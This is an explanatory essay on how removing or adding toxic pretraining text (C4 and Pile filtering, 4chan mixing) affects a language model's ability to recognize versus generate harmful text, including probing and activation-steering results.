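# Keeping a language model able to recognize harmful text without training it to write such text

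## Recognizing harmful text and producing it: two abilities and how they are measured

Large language models learn from large amounts of text, much of it from the web, and some of that text is abusive, threatening or dangerous. Developers commonly remove part of it before training so that the model will not write anything similar. But developers also increasingly use language models as moderators, which have to identify the slurs, threats and dangerous requests that developers do not want them to write. A model may not learn to do this if its training text contains no examples. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) tested the two abilities separately and found that removing toxic pages made models less likely to write toxic text but also worse at detecting it.

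Harmful text is text that a developer does not want the model to produce. In most experiments on the subject, researchers identify it with an automatic classifier for toxicity, which is roughly rude or abusive language.

### One sentence, four tasks

The sentence "People like you should be run out of this town" contains no slurs or swearing, yet most readers would take it as an attack.

A model recognizes the sentence as harmful if it can tell the sentence apart from harmless text, such as "People like you should be proud of this town", which shares most of its words. Recognition in this sense requires no rule or explanation.

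When a model classifies text under a stated policy, it also has to apply a rule. If a forum forbids calls to expel people because of their religion, the model has to work out whom the sentence addresses before it can answer. If the forum forbids only explicit threats to kill, the sentence may stay up, even if it is offensive. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes models that judge messages against a written policy supplied by the developer.

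When a journalist asks why a councillor had to resign over a harmful sentence, a model that quotes the sentence in its answer is discussing it. Philosophers call this mentioning words, as opposed to using them. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) found that even recent language models confused the two. The models flagged people who quoted hateful remarks to condemn them, although prompts that taught the distinction reduced these errors.

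Finally, a model produces the sentence when someone types "People like you should be" and the model adds "run out of this town", with nothing to mark the words as a quotation. The output may contain exactly the same words as the answer to the journalist, so a developer who wants to prevent only production cannot simply ban the words. There are also cases in between. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, summarized rules that forbid a model to generate certain restricted material but allow it to transform such material when a user supplies the text.

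### Next-token prediction

A token is the unit of text a model reads and predicts, a word or part of a word. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model works through a very large body of text and at each position gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training procedure looks up which token actually came next and computes a loss:

loss at position *i* = −log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1})

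If the model assigns "town" a probability of 0.1 after the text "People like you should be run out of this", the loss is about 2.3. At a probability of 0.5, it is about 0.7. Training adjusts the model's parameters slightly to lower the total loss, and repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens.

During training, each token is first a target for the model to predict and then context for predicting later tokens. When "run" is the target after "People like you should be", the loss pushes the model to make "run" more probable after such an opening, which gives it practice in writing the sentence. "Run" then becomes part of the context. If the next line of the thread is "What a vile thing to say to a neighbour", the model can predict that reply well only if its internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) represent the earlier line as an attack, so learning to predict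 the reply gives it practice in reading.

The standard loss sums the prediction error at every token position, so a harmful passage in the training data gives the model practice at both recognizing and producing such text. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) describes next-token prediction as entangling the two abilities for this reason.

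An early hint that the two abilities rise together came from Meta's OPT-175B, a model whose training data included a large amount of unmoderated Reddit discussion. In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) asked it and GPT-3's Davinci model to classify statements as racist, sexist or neither. With a few worked examples in the prompt, OPT-175B reached an F1 score of 0.81 against Davinci's 0.67. (F1 combines the share of flagged statements that were hateful with the share of hateful statements that the model flagged; 1 is perfect.) OPT-175B also wrote toxic continuations more often than Davinci did. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the Reddit text had raised the model's "propensity to generate and detect" toxic language. This comparison could not confirm their suspicion, because the two models differed in other ways and Davinci's public interface may have included extra safety controls.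 A proper test requires models that differ only in how their training treated the harmful text.

### Four ways to treat a harmful passage

A developer who finds such a passage in the pretraining data has four main options:

- Remove it, which developers call filtering: the model neither reads the passage nor learns to predict it.
- Train on it normally: every token in the passage is both target and context.
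- Keep it as context only: the model reads the passage, but the procedure sets the loss on its tokens to zero (loss masking), as in one version of Wang and colleagues' method SLUNG.
- Keep it with a label: the model trains on the passage together with a written note such as "This is a toxic post."

The first option avoids practice in writing harmful text but also loses the practice in reading it. The third is meant to keep only the reading practice. A label leaves the harmful words in place as training targets and relies on the model to associate them with the label, so that a different label at the time of use will produce different text.

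### Measuring recognition

Researchers have three usual ways to find out whether a model can recognize harmful text, and the results do not always agree.

Fine-tuning continues training a pretrained model on a smaller dataset, here one in which every example has a label such as "offensive" or "not offensive". The model is then scored on examples it has not seen. Longpre and colleagues did this with Social Bias Frames, DynaHate and ToxiGen, which define harm differently. The Social Bias Frames task concerns offensiveness. DynaHate collects hate speech in adversarial rounds meant to be hard for classifiers. ToxiGen consists of machine-written statements about demographic groups, many of them hateful only by implication. All the models were fine-tuned on the same labelled examples, so a systematic difference in their scores has to come from pretraining.

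The labelled examples used in this method also teach the model about toxicity. A model that learned little about abuse in pretraining can catch up during fine-tuning, so the method may well understate how much filtering weakens the model's ability to recognize toxic text. It is also a poor measure of what the model could do before fine-tuning.

A linear probe leaves the model as it is. The researcher runs each text through the model, records the activations *h* at some point inside it, and fits a simple classifier to them:

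ŷ = g(W*h* + b)

Fitting changes only W and b; g turns the result into a prediction. Wang and colleagues fitted probes to last-layer activations for 8,000 texts from CivilComments, a collection of reader comments from news sites, and tested them on 2,000 more. Toxic and harmless comments were equal in number. They reported AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random harmful example above a random harmless one; 0.5 is chance. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) used 8,960 ToxiGen texts to fit a separate probe to each of their model's 384 attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another.

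A good probe score shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) demonstrated the problem using small networks and synthetic data. Its probes recovered a property with accuracy well above chance even when the property was random noise that could not have helped with the network's task. So a probe might easily separate the "run out of" sentence from the "proud of" sentence even though the same model answers at random when asked which one is hostile.

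Part of a probe's accuracy may reflect what the probe itself learned from the labels, so *Excess Separability* (2026) recommends comparison with control tasks that use randomized labels. The probe may also have found an easier distinction than the intended one. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered medical text from the training data and found that probes on the resulting models still separated medical from non-medical tokens almost as well as before, but did worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford suspect that the models were separating tokens they had trained on from tokens they had not, which is a much simpler task than judging whether a text is toxic. A poor probe score is only weak evidence that a model lacks the information, since it may be there in a form that a linear classifier cannot read.

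The most direct way to measure recognition is to ask the model whether a text is harmful. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), the prompt shows a comment and then asks, "Is the passage above toxic?" A few-shot version first shows several other comments with correct answers. Asking directly comes closest to what a moderator needs, but it also tests whether the model can follow the format. In the OPT comparison, Davinci scored 0.67 when the permitted answers were yes, no and neither, and 0.35 when they were only yes and no, although the two formats do not pose quite the same task.

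Small models do badly when prompted to identify toxic text. In *Scaling Language Models* (2021), which introduced DeepMind's Gopher, the smaller models classified CivilComments no better than chance, and even the largest, with 280 billion parameters, reached only about 0.76 AUROC with 20 examples in the prompt. In *Toxicity Detection with Generative Prompt-based Inference* (2022), GPT-2 large scored barely above chance on yes/no questions. The same model gave promising results when the researchers compared how probable the passage was after different descriptions of it, so it had some relevant knowledge that the yes/no questions didn't reveal. Current models are far better at answering questions, but the problem still matters for experiments on pretraining data. Longpre, Li, Wang and their colleagues all used models of roughly one billion parameters. A bare question might reveal very little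 about what a model of that size can recognize, which is a good reason to fine-tune it or fit a probe.

A gain on one measure or dataset may not carry over to another. In *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025), a linear probe on the NV-Embed model beat a fine-tuned E5 model by about 3 points on ToxiGen, but the fine-tuned E5 did better on DynaHate and Social Bias Frames. The comparison changes both the model and the method, so it cannot show which of them caused the reversal.

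### Measuring generation

The usual test of whether a model produces harmful text is *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020). It uses 100,000 sentences from web pages linked on Reddit, 25,000 from each quarter of a toxicity scale. Each sentence is cut in half, and the model continues the first half. Gehman and colleagues drew 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt and reported two figures: the highest toxicity score among the 25, averaged over prompts, and the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scored 0.5 or more. For GPT-2, that share was 88% of the toxic prompts and 48% of the harmless ones.

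A model that writes something toxic in 3% of its continuations has about a 53% chance of doing so at least once in 25, so the 48% does not mean that GPT-2 answered harmless prompts with abuse half the time. Later experiments often use versions of the test that need less computation. Wang and colleagues took 2,000 prompts and used greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable next token, so each prompt yields one continuation. That can miss harmful text that the model would write only occasionally. Scores from studies with different procedures are not comparable, even when the prompts come from the same dataset.

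The toxicity scores, which range from 0 to 1, come from Perspective API, a free classifier that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive people out of a discussion. Polite instructions for making a poison don't fit this definition, so a low score on RealToxicityPrompts is evidence about abuse but almost no evidence about dangerous information.

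Perspective is decent but uneven at the task it was built for. Gehman and colleagues compared its scores with their own judgments and found 88% agreement on 100 web documents and 80% on 100 texts written by GPT-2. It did somewhat worse on machine-written text, which is what it scores in the generation test. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) goes further in its criticisms, which draw on a review of 241 papers. Perspective scores a text without information about who wrote it, to whom, or in reply to what. It tends to flag harmless mentions of minority identities, African-American English and people arguing against hate, while missing hate that readers have to infer. It might miss a sentence such as "People like you should be run out of this town."

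Jigsaw also retrained the classifier without announcing every change. When researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. A model could therefore look safer than an older one only because it was tested later. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets December 31, 2026 as the last day of service, after which nobody can score a new model's continuations with the same tool.

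The most awkward problem in experiments on training data is that researchers often use Perspective both to filter the data and to score the resulting models' output, as Longpre and colleagues did. If Perspective misses a kind of hateful text, that text stays in the training data and also goes uncounted in the output, so filtering may look more effective than it is. The recognition tests that Longpre and colleagues used avoid this problem because Social Bias Frames, DynaHate and ToxiGen have their own labels.

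## Removing toxic pages from two web corpora

Comparing OPT-175B with Davinci can't show what toxic training text does to a model, because the two differ in too many ways. In 2023, Longpre and colleagues ran a controlled comparison. They pretrained 1.5-billion-parameter models of the same design on different versions of the same text, some with the toxic pages removed.

### The corpora and the filter

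The text came from two public collections. C4 is a 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, filtered to keep well-formed English. The original C4 also excludes every page that contains a word from a list of obscenities, but Longpre and colleagues skipped that step so they could test it separately. The Pile combines 22 sources, including books, scientific papers, court filings, computer code and web pages.

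Longpre and colleagues removed every document whose Perspective toxicity score was above a threshold and trained a separate model for each of five thresholds, from 0.95 down to 0.3. The loosest filter removed 2.3% of C4 and the strictest removed 39.2%.

The strict filter removed two fifths of C4, and much of that text must have been something other than abuse. The C4 documents classed as highly toxic were about 2.5 times as long as the average document, five times as profane and 4.6 times as sexually explicit. Longpre and colleagues suggest that books may explain this pattern, since well-edited fiction often contains strong language and erotic scenes. The filter probably missed some abuse too. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of any input, an undocumented limit. If the limit applied here, a page with a polite article followed by vicious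 comments could have passed even the strictest filter.

Every model trained for 88,064 steps on batches of 4,096 sequences of 512 tokens each, or about 185 billion tokens, regardless of corpus size. Filtering therefore made the training text less varied but did not shorten training.

To measure recognition, Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned each model separately on Social Bias Frames, ToxiGen and DynaHate. Each run used 10,000 steps of 128 labelled examples, or 1.28 million examples counting repeats, which gave the models a good chance to learn anything they had missed in pretraining. Longpre and colleagues tested the models separately on DynaHate's third and fourth rounds, so that dataset counts twice in the results.

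They measured toxic generation without fine-tuning, using three figures. The first two are the usual RealToxicityPrompts measures: the share of toxic prompts and the share of harmless prompts that lead to at least one toxic continuation in 25. The third is the average share of toxic continuations after prompts that mention a gender, race or religion.

### Results on C4

The four test columns below give AUROC multiplied by 100. The last two columns give the average percentage change from the unfiltered model, first for the recognition tests and then for the generation figures.

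| Pages removed from C4 | Data left | Social Bias Frames | ToxiGen | DynaHate, round 3 | DynaHate, round 4 | Recognition | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity below 0.06 | 92.2% | 93.2 | 91.4 | 90.0 | 85.7 | +1.4% | +15.6% |
| None | 100% | 91.2 | 91.1 | 89.0 | 84.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Toxicity above 0.95 | 97.7% | 90.7 | 91.3 | 87.7 | 83.4 | −0.7% | 0.0% |
| Toxicity above 0.9 | 94.9% | 90.4 | 90.6 | 87.5 | 83.9 | −0.9% | −9.0% |
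| Toxicity above 0.7 | 85.8% | 90.5 | 90.5 | 86.1 | 82.8 | −1.6% | −23.8% |
| Toxicity above 0.5 | 75.8% | 89.8 | 90.5 | 86.9 | 81.9 | −1.8% | −35.0% |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 60.8% | 89.4 | 90.2 | 82.1 | 75.6 | −5.2% | −52.1% |
| Any word on the obscenity list | 78.6% | 89.8 | 90.7 | 87.0 | 81.8 | −1.8% | −25.6% |

Models trained on more strictly filtered data wrote less toxic text but were worse at recognizing it. Generation changed far more in percentage terms. At a threshold of 0.7, for instance, toxic generation fell by 23.8% and recognition by only 1.6%, which looks like a very good tradeoff for a developer who cares mainly about output.

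The largest loss, 5.2%, is an average of four quite different results:

- Social Bias Frames: (89.4 − 91.2) / 91.2 = −2.0%
- ToxiGen: (90.2 − 91.1) / 91.1 = −1.0%
- DynaHate, round 3: (82.1 − 89.0) / 89.0 = −7.8%
- DynaHate, round 4: (75.6 − 84.2) / 84.2 = −10.2%

The two DynaHate rounds supply about 86% of the total fall. Without them, the average loss would be 1.5%.

Percentages also make a drop in AUROC look smaller than it is, because random guessing already scores 50. Given one random hateful example and one random harmless example from DynaHate's fourth round, the unfiltered model ranked them the wrong way round 15.8% of the time. The strictly filtered model did so 24.4% of the time, about 1.5 times as often, which a moderation team would notice. On ToxiGen, the error rate rose only from 8.9% to 9.8%.

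Filtering may have reduced performance most on DynaHate because people wrote its examples to fool a classifier. Perhaps a model can learn the usual signs of offensive language during fine-tuning, and needs broader exposure to abuse only when those signs are missing or misleading. The ToxiGen results make this explanation less convincing, since much of the hate in that dataset is also implicit and filtering hardly affected performance on it.

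The 5.2% drop in recognition is also the most extreme result in the study. Recognition fell only 1.8% at a threshold of 0.5, so most of the loss came from lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3. Filtering the Pile at 0.3 left 60.1% of the data, almost the same share as on C4, but recognition fell by only 2.7%, and the fourth-round DynaHate score went from 84.1 to 81.3. Toxic generation also fell less, by 31.1%.

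Removing pages with the obscenity list, which does not use Perspective, still reduced toxic generation by 25.6% on C4 and 28.0% on the Pile. The reduction therefore does not depend on using the same classifier to filter the data and score the output, although Perspective and the list probably miss some of the same toxic text.

Longpre and colleagues also ran an inverse filter, which removed the least toxic pages of C4, those scoring below 0.06. The resulting model beat the unfiltered one on all four recognition tests. But it also wrote at least one toxic continuation for 49.6% of harmless prompts, compared with 41.8% for the unfiltered model.

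The size of this filter's effect is slightly surprising, because it removed under 8% of the data and raised the share of the corpus with a toxicity score above 0.5 only from about 24% to 26%. The higher share of toxic text may not fully explain the effect. The filter also raised scores by an average of 1.7% on question-answering tests unrelated to toxicity, so the pages it removed may have been poor training material.

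### Less text or less toxic text

The filtered models also had less text to learn from, which could explain their results. The best way to test this would be to remove the same amount of text at random. Longpre and colleagues did not do this, but several of their other models provide a similar comparison.

Some of these models were trained on text filtered for quality instead of toxicity. The filter's classifier, which Google had already used for PaLM and GLaM, favours pages that resemble Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. The strictest version left only 45.6% of C4, far less than any toxicity filter did, and recognition rose by 1.8%. When 73.3% of C4 remained, recognition rose by 1.2% if low-quality pages had been removed but fell by 0.9% if high-quality pages had been removed, so the amount of text did not decide the result.

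In a similar comparison on the Pile, removing code and mathematics left 80.9% of the data and raised recognition by 0.2%. Removing documents with toxicity above 0.5 left 80.7% and lowered recognition by 1.6%. A model learns little about insults from code, so this isn't quite the same as removing random English pages, but it does rule out the simplest objection, that any cut of this size would lower recognition.

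*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) includes the missing control for corpus size, though it measured social bias, not recognition of harmful text. In its training corpus, 3.39% of sentences were toxic or hateful. Removing them significantly reduced the model's bias and slightly harmed its general performance. Removing an equal number of non-toxic sentences harmed performance about as much but did not reduce bias as much. The smaller corpus could therefore explain the lost performance, but not all of the reduction in bias.

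A more serious objection is that toxicity filters remove good text. Longpre and colleagues found that highly toxic documents had higher text quality, on average, than documents with low toxicity. The models trained on filtered C4 also got worse at answering ordinary questions, by 1.2% at a threshold of 0.7, 2.0% at 0.5 and 2.7% at 0.3. At 0.7 and 0.5, these losses are not far from the losses in recognition. The quality filter and the inverse toxicity filter improved both recognition and question answering. Some of the lost recognition could therefore come from a general loss of ability.

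The effect of the strictest toxicity filter is harder to explain this way. Removing the high-quality pages from C4 lowered question answering scores by 3.1% and recognition scores by only 0.9%. The strictest filter, which removed pages with toxicity above 0.3, lowered question answering scores slightly less, by 2.7%, and recognition scores far more, by 5.2%. This is the study's best evidence that filtering can damage recognition in particular, but it depends on the one model whose DynaHate scores dropped so sharply.

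### How reliable the small differences are

Most of the recognition effects are smaller than 2%, and the cost of pretraining kept Longpre and colleagues from repeating their runs. They gave confidence intervals for the prompts about gender, race and religion but not for the recognition scores, so readers can't tell directly how much a score would change if the model were retrained.

The appendix reports different scores for the same unfiltered C4 model in its toxicity-filter and quality-filter results. The model scores 91.2 in one table and 93.1 in the other on Social Bias Frames, and 89.0 and 87.4 on DynaHate's third round. The differences may come from separate training or fine-tuning runs. The 1.9-point gap on Social Bias Frames is slightly larger than the 1.8 points the model lost on that test under the strictest toxicity filter, so a change of one or two points on a single dataset is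 weak evidence that filtering had an effect.

The average over all four tests varies much less, at 88.9 in one table and 88.8 in the other. Recalculating the C4 results against the other baseline changes the recognition loss from 5.2% to 5.1% at a threshold of 0.3, and from 1.6% to 1.4% at 0.7. With only two measurements, the close agreement may be partly luck, but the main finding holds with either baseline.

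On both C4 and the Pile, the recognition loss grows at every step from the loosest threshold to the strictest. The losses on the Pile are 0.5%, 0.9%, 1.0%, 1.6% and 2.7%. If the threshold made no difference, five scores would fall into this order by chance once in 120 times, and here it happened on both corpora. This order is more persuasive than the size of any one loss, so it is reasonable to believe that stricter toxicity filtering lowers recognition. How much a moderate filter lowers it is still uncertain.

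The caption on the quality-filter table in the appendix is wrong. Longpre and colleagues wrote there that quality filtering decreases the ability to identify toxicity, but their numbers show an increase at three of the four thresholds and a fall of 0.1% at the other. They correctly describe an improvement in the main text. The caption closely resembles the one on the toxicity-filter table, so it may be a copying mistake.

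Other researchers tend to leave out these details when they cite the study. The survey *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) reports that toxicity filtering reduces a model's ability to identify toxicity but doesn't give the size of the loss, so a reader could easily imagine one much larger than the 1.6% at a threshold of 0.7. Li and colleagues later found an effect in the same direction when they added 4chan posts to clean text. Once Jigsaw closes Perspective, nobody will be able to replicate the original filter exactly, although anyone can still use the obscenity list.

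### Removing books and web pages from the Pile

Longpre and colleagues also removed whole sources from the Pile, one at a time, regardless of toxicity. Removing the books, OpenWeb (pages linked from upvoted Reddit posts) or the Pile's portion of Common Crawl hurt recognition most.

Books and OpenWeb each made up 6.9% of the data. Removing Books lowered recognition by 1.3% and generation by 6.2%, and removing OpenWeb lowered them by 1.5% and 5.2%. Removing Common Crawl, 26.9% of the data, lowered recognition by 1.9% but generation by only 2.1%. Books and web pages had the highest concentrations of text that Perspective classed as toxic, so these results fit the idea that training on toxic text improves a model at both tasks.

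These results also fit the more general explanation. Question answering fell by 2.7% without books and by 4.8% without Common Crawl. Both sources cover many subjects in varied language, so a model trained without either may have more trouble with any difficult text. Removing the source that Longpre and colleagues call Social, which contains chat logs, emails, subtitles and Hacker News posts, made almost no difference to how well the model recognized toxic text, but Social was only 1.2% of the Pile.

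The evidence for these effects on toxic generation is weak. Most of the fall after removing books comes from the prompts about gender, race and religion, where the share of toxic continuations went from 4.6% to 4.0%. The margins of error, 0.7 and 0.8 points, are both larger than the change. On toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, the share barely changed, from 88.9% to 87.4%. Removing Wikipedia, an unlikely source of toxic text, raised toxic generation by 4.2%, perhaps because the remaining text was slightly less neutral on average.

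### Toxic output after filtering

Even the C4 model trained with the strictest filter, which kept only documents scoring 0.3 or less, wrote at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or more for 55.0% of the toxic prompts and 19.8% of the harmless ones. The model could therefore write toxic text without training on pages that Perspective scored as toxic overall. Some of this ability probably came from abuse that the filter missed. Some may have come from combining harmless words. For example, the sentence "People like you should be run out of this town" contains no word that a filter would remove.

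Experiments with image generators support the second possibility. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) removed every training image that a safety classifier had flagged, and 16.6% of the resulting model's images were still unsafe. When they kept only images that passed four classifiers, the figure was 13.6%. Nine tenths of the test prompts were attempts to obtain unsafe images; on the ordinary prompts, only about 1% of the output was unsafe. Friedrich and colleagues suspect that the model combines individually safe elements into unsafe pictures. Language models may not behave the same way, but producing cruel text requires even less specialized material than producing a cruel picture.

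Filtering may work better against specialized knowledge than against toxicity. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models trained on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats resisted later attempts to restore that knowledge. It suggests this is because such knowledge is precise and comes from a small subset of documents. Toxicity, by contrast, is spread through ordinary language, and a model can reconstruct an insult much more easily than a laboratory procedure.

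Longpre and colleagues concluded that developers should prioritize recognition during pretraining, because later training and controls on the model's output can reduce toxic generation. They recommended the inverse filter for developers who want a model mainly to identify toxic text, but their results make this recommendation doubtful. The model trained on the best 45.6% of C4 by quality did about as well as the inverse-filtered model on the four recognition tests, scoring 93.3, 91.4, 89.9 and 86.6. It was also less likely to write something toxic after a harmless prompt (44.7% against 49.6%). Longpre and colleagues found little difference in toxicity between high-quality and low-quality pages, so a developer may be able to get much of the gain in recognition by choosing better text, without deliberately making the corpus more toxic.

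## Adding 4chan posts to clean web text

A toxicity filter removes good writing along with abuse, so a model trained on the remaining text misses both. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by adding toxic text instead. They trained versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about one billion parameters, on the same clean text from C4 and mixed in different amounts of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. The models trained on more 4chan were better at recognizing toxic text, but they also wrote more of it, up to a 20% share of 4chan. After Li and colleagues applied methods for suppressing toxic text, some of these models wrote less of it than the model trained only on clean text.

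### What the design controls for

The posts came from /pol/, 4chan's politics board. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025), which used part of the same collection of about 4 million discussions, describes the board as notorious for racist, sexist and often obscene remarks. Li and colleagues set the 4chan share at 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25% of the training data and trained two models with different random seeds at each level. The total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. (The stated shares must be approximate, since the 5.6 billion extra tokens make up 22% of the largest corpus.)

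Every model was trained on the same amount of C4. If a model trained with 4chan does worse on some test, missing clean text can't be the reason, though it could be for Longpre and colleagues' filtered models.

The models with more 4chan data also trained on more text overall, up to 28% more, so differences between models could come from the amount of text rather than its content. Li and colleagues checked whether this mattered for general ability by comparing models after equal numbers of tokens. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, accuracy went from 31.2% without 4chan to 32.8% at a 20% share, then back to 31.4% at 25%. These scores are not far above the 25% expected from guessing. They did not report an equal-token comparison for recognizing toxicity.

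A bigger problem is that 4chan differs from C4 in much more than toxicity. Its posts are informal and political, and they constantly mention ethnic and religious groups. The statements in ToxiGen, the main recognition test, are also about such groups, so a model might improve on it just by training on more text about them. The obvious control would be civil posts on the same subjects. *Generative Data Refinement* suggests a way to get them. It used Gemini 1.5 Pro to rewrite /pol/ discussions, which greatly reduced their toxicity scores. Training one model on the original posts and another on the rewritten ones would come much closer to isolating the effect of the abuse.

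### A small gain in recognition

To measure recognition, Li and colleagues showed each model four worked examples and asked whether a ToxiGen statement was toxic, yes or no. Detection improved consistently as the 4chan share of the training data rose. The models scored only between 50% and 58% on BoolQ, a general test in the same yes/no format, and those scores did not rise with the 4chan share. A general improvement at answering yes/no questions is therefore unlikely to explain the ToxiGen result.

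They also fitted their linear probes, one for each of the 384 attention heads, on four fifths of the ToxiGen texts and tested them on the rest. Average accuracy was higher in the model trained on 25% 4chan data than in the model trained on none, by 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points (95% confidence interval, p = 0.0002).

One percentage point is about 18 of the 1,792 test texts, so the typical head barely improved. The low p-value means that chance differences between heads are unlikely to explain the gap, but even a very small gap can have a low p-value. The test also compared the heads of only two models. Heads in the same model are trained together, so 384 of them are much weaker evidence than 384 separately trained models would be.

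Li and colleagues emphasize the most accurate heads because their steering method changes only the 30 best of 384. The model trained with 4chan posts had more heads with unusually high accuracy, which is more useful for steering than a slight improvement in every head.

Another of their tests is less convincing. They fitted probes to a different set of labelled comments and listed the 50 vocabulary items closest to each model's toxicity direction. By their count, about 6 were toxic for the clean model and 11 for the model trained with 4chan. The second list includes "stupid" and "mock", but also "Jew" and "Jews". A direction close to a group's name may partly track who a text is about, a known cause of false alarms in toxicity classifiers.

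### Features that share a direction

Li and colleagues explain their results with superposition, an idea from interpretability research. A language model seems to represent many properties of a text, called features, as directions in its activation space. It has more features than the space has dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles and some have to overlap.

To measure the overlap, Li and colleagues define the entanglement of feature *i* as

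E_i = max over j ≠ i of |v_i · v_j|

Here v_i is a vector of length 1 pointing in the feature's direction. The measure is 0 if the feature is at right angles to every other feature, and 1 if it lies on the same line as one of them.

When the lines of three features in a plane are evenly spaced, 60 degrees apart, each feature has an entanglement of cos 60° = 0.5. If two of them move until they are 20 degrees apart and the third is 80 degrees from both, the third feature's entanglement falls to 0.17 and that of the other two rises to 0.94.

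Crowded directions make it hard to change one feature without disturbing others. Pushing the activations 10 units along the third direction moves them only 1.7 units along either of the other two, but pushing them 10 units along one of the crowded directions moves them 9.4 units along its neighbour. If toxicity has a crowded direction, suppressing toxicity will also damage an unrelated feature.

Li and colleagues then built a toy model to test whether more data about a feature gives it a less crowded direction. Three simple sequence generators (cyclic Markov chains) used the same four symbols in different orders. Each combination of a generator and its latest symbol counted as a feature, making 12 features that the network had to represent in only four dimensions.

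A result called the Welch bound limits how well any network could do this. With N features in M dimensions, the largest overlap is at least

√((N − M) / ((N − 1)M)) = √((12 − 4) / (11 × 4)) = √(8/44) ≈ 0.43

So however the network arranges the 12 directions, at least one pair must overlap by 0.43 or more.

Li and colleagues made one generator rarer than the other two, to varying degrees, and trained 10 networks on each mixture. When that generator supplied very little data, its features were more entangled than the others. As its share increased, their entanglement fell towards the ordinary level of about 0.8, which is well above the theoretical minimum.

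By analogy with the toy network, toxicity in C4 is the rare generator, and adding 4chan gives it a clearer direction. But Li and colleagues measured probe accuracy in OLMo-1B, not entanglement, and a probe can separate toxic from harmless statements very well along a direction that still overlaps with, for instance, the one for religion. Extending the toy network's result to the language model is therefore only a plausible guess.

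Some independent evidence supports the general idea. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied facts such as which capital belongs to which country. The more often the two names appeared together in the training data, the better a linear map could reproduce the step from one to the other (a correlation of 0.82). In OLMo-1B, the map became reliable once the pairs in a relation had appeared together about 4,000 times on average, which is a small number compared with billions of tokens of 4chan. If toxicity behaved the same way, ordinary web text might well contain enough of it already, though Merullo and colleagues tested only factual relations.

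A later study also suggests that a model can form a direction of this kind without added toxic text. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for directions linked to character traits at 17 points in the ordinary pretraining of OLMo-3-7B. They extracted a usable direction for "evil", meaning a wish to harm or manipulate people, within the first 0.22% of training. They used it to make the model more evil, which may be easier than removing a trait cleanly. They did not vary the amount of toxic text, so adding 4chan posts could still improve a direction that would have formed anyway.

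### Steering the models away from toxicity

Activation steering changes a model's activations while it is writing and leaves its parameters alone. Li and colleagues used the version from *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), which introduced it to make models answer more truthfully. The method ranks the attention heads by probe accuracy and selects the best ones. As the model generates text, it then shifts the output *h* of each selected head:

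h_new = h − α σ v

Here *v* is the head's toxicity direction, σ is how much the head's activations normally vary along it, and α sets the strength. Li and colleagues used strengths of 4, 8 and 12, which they call weak, medium and strong.

They gave each model 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts, and used Perspective to rate the continuations for toxicity. The toxicity figures below run from 0 to 100. The loss columns give the average next-token loss on ordinary web text, which rises if steering damages the model's general language ability.

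| Treatment | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 31.15 | 46.08 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.12 | 29.07 | 31.00 | 24.84 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 | 24.83 | 20.09 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 | 8.19 | 20.41 | 14.28 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
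| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 | 13.33 | 7.11 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Without treatment, the model trained with 4chan was more toxic than the clean model on both sets of prompts. Weak steering made it less toxic than the clean model. On ToxiGen, steering lowered the 4chan model's score by about 33 points and the clean model's by only 5, while raising both models' loss by 0.03. This result, the strongest in the study, also compares well with MEDA and INST, two methods that write toxicity labels into the training text, which scored 22.02 and 18.99 on ToxiGen at a higher loss.

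Strong steering lowered the 4chan model's toxicity score on ToxiGen to 2.63, but seriously damaged its ability to predict text. The model's loss rose from 2.62 to 3.23, which means the typical (geometric mean) probability it gave to the correct next token fell from 7.3% to 4.0%. A model can also get a low toxicity score by writing text that makes little sense, so the 2.63 isn't impressive on its own.

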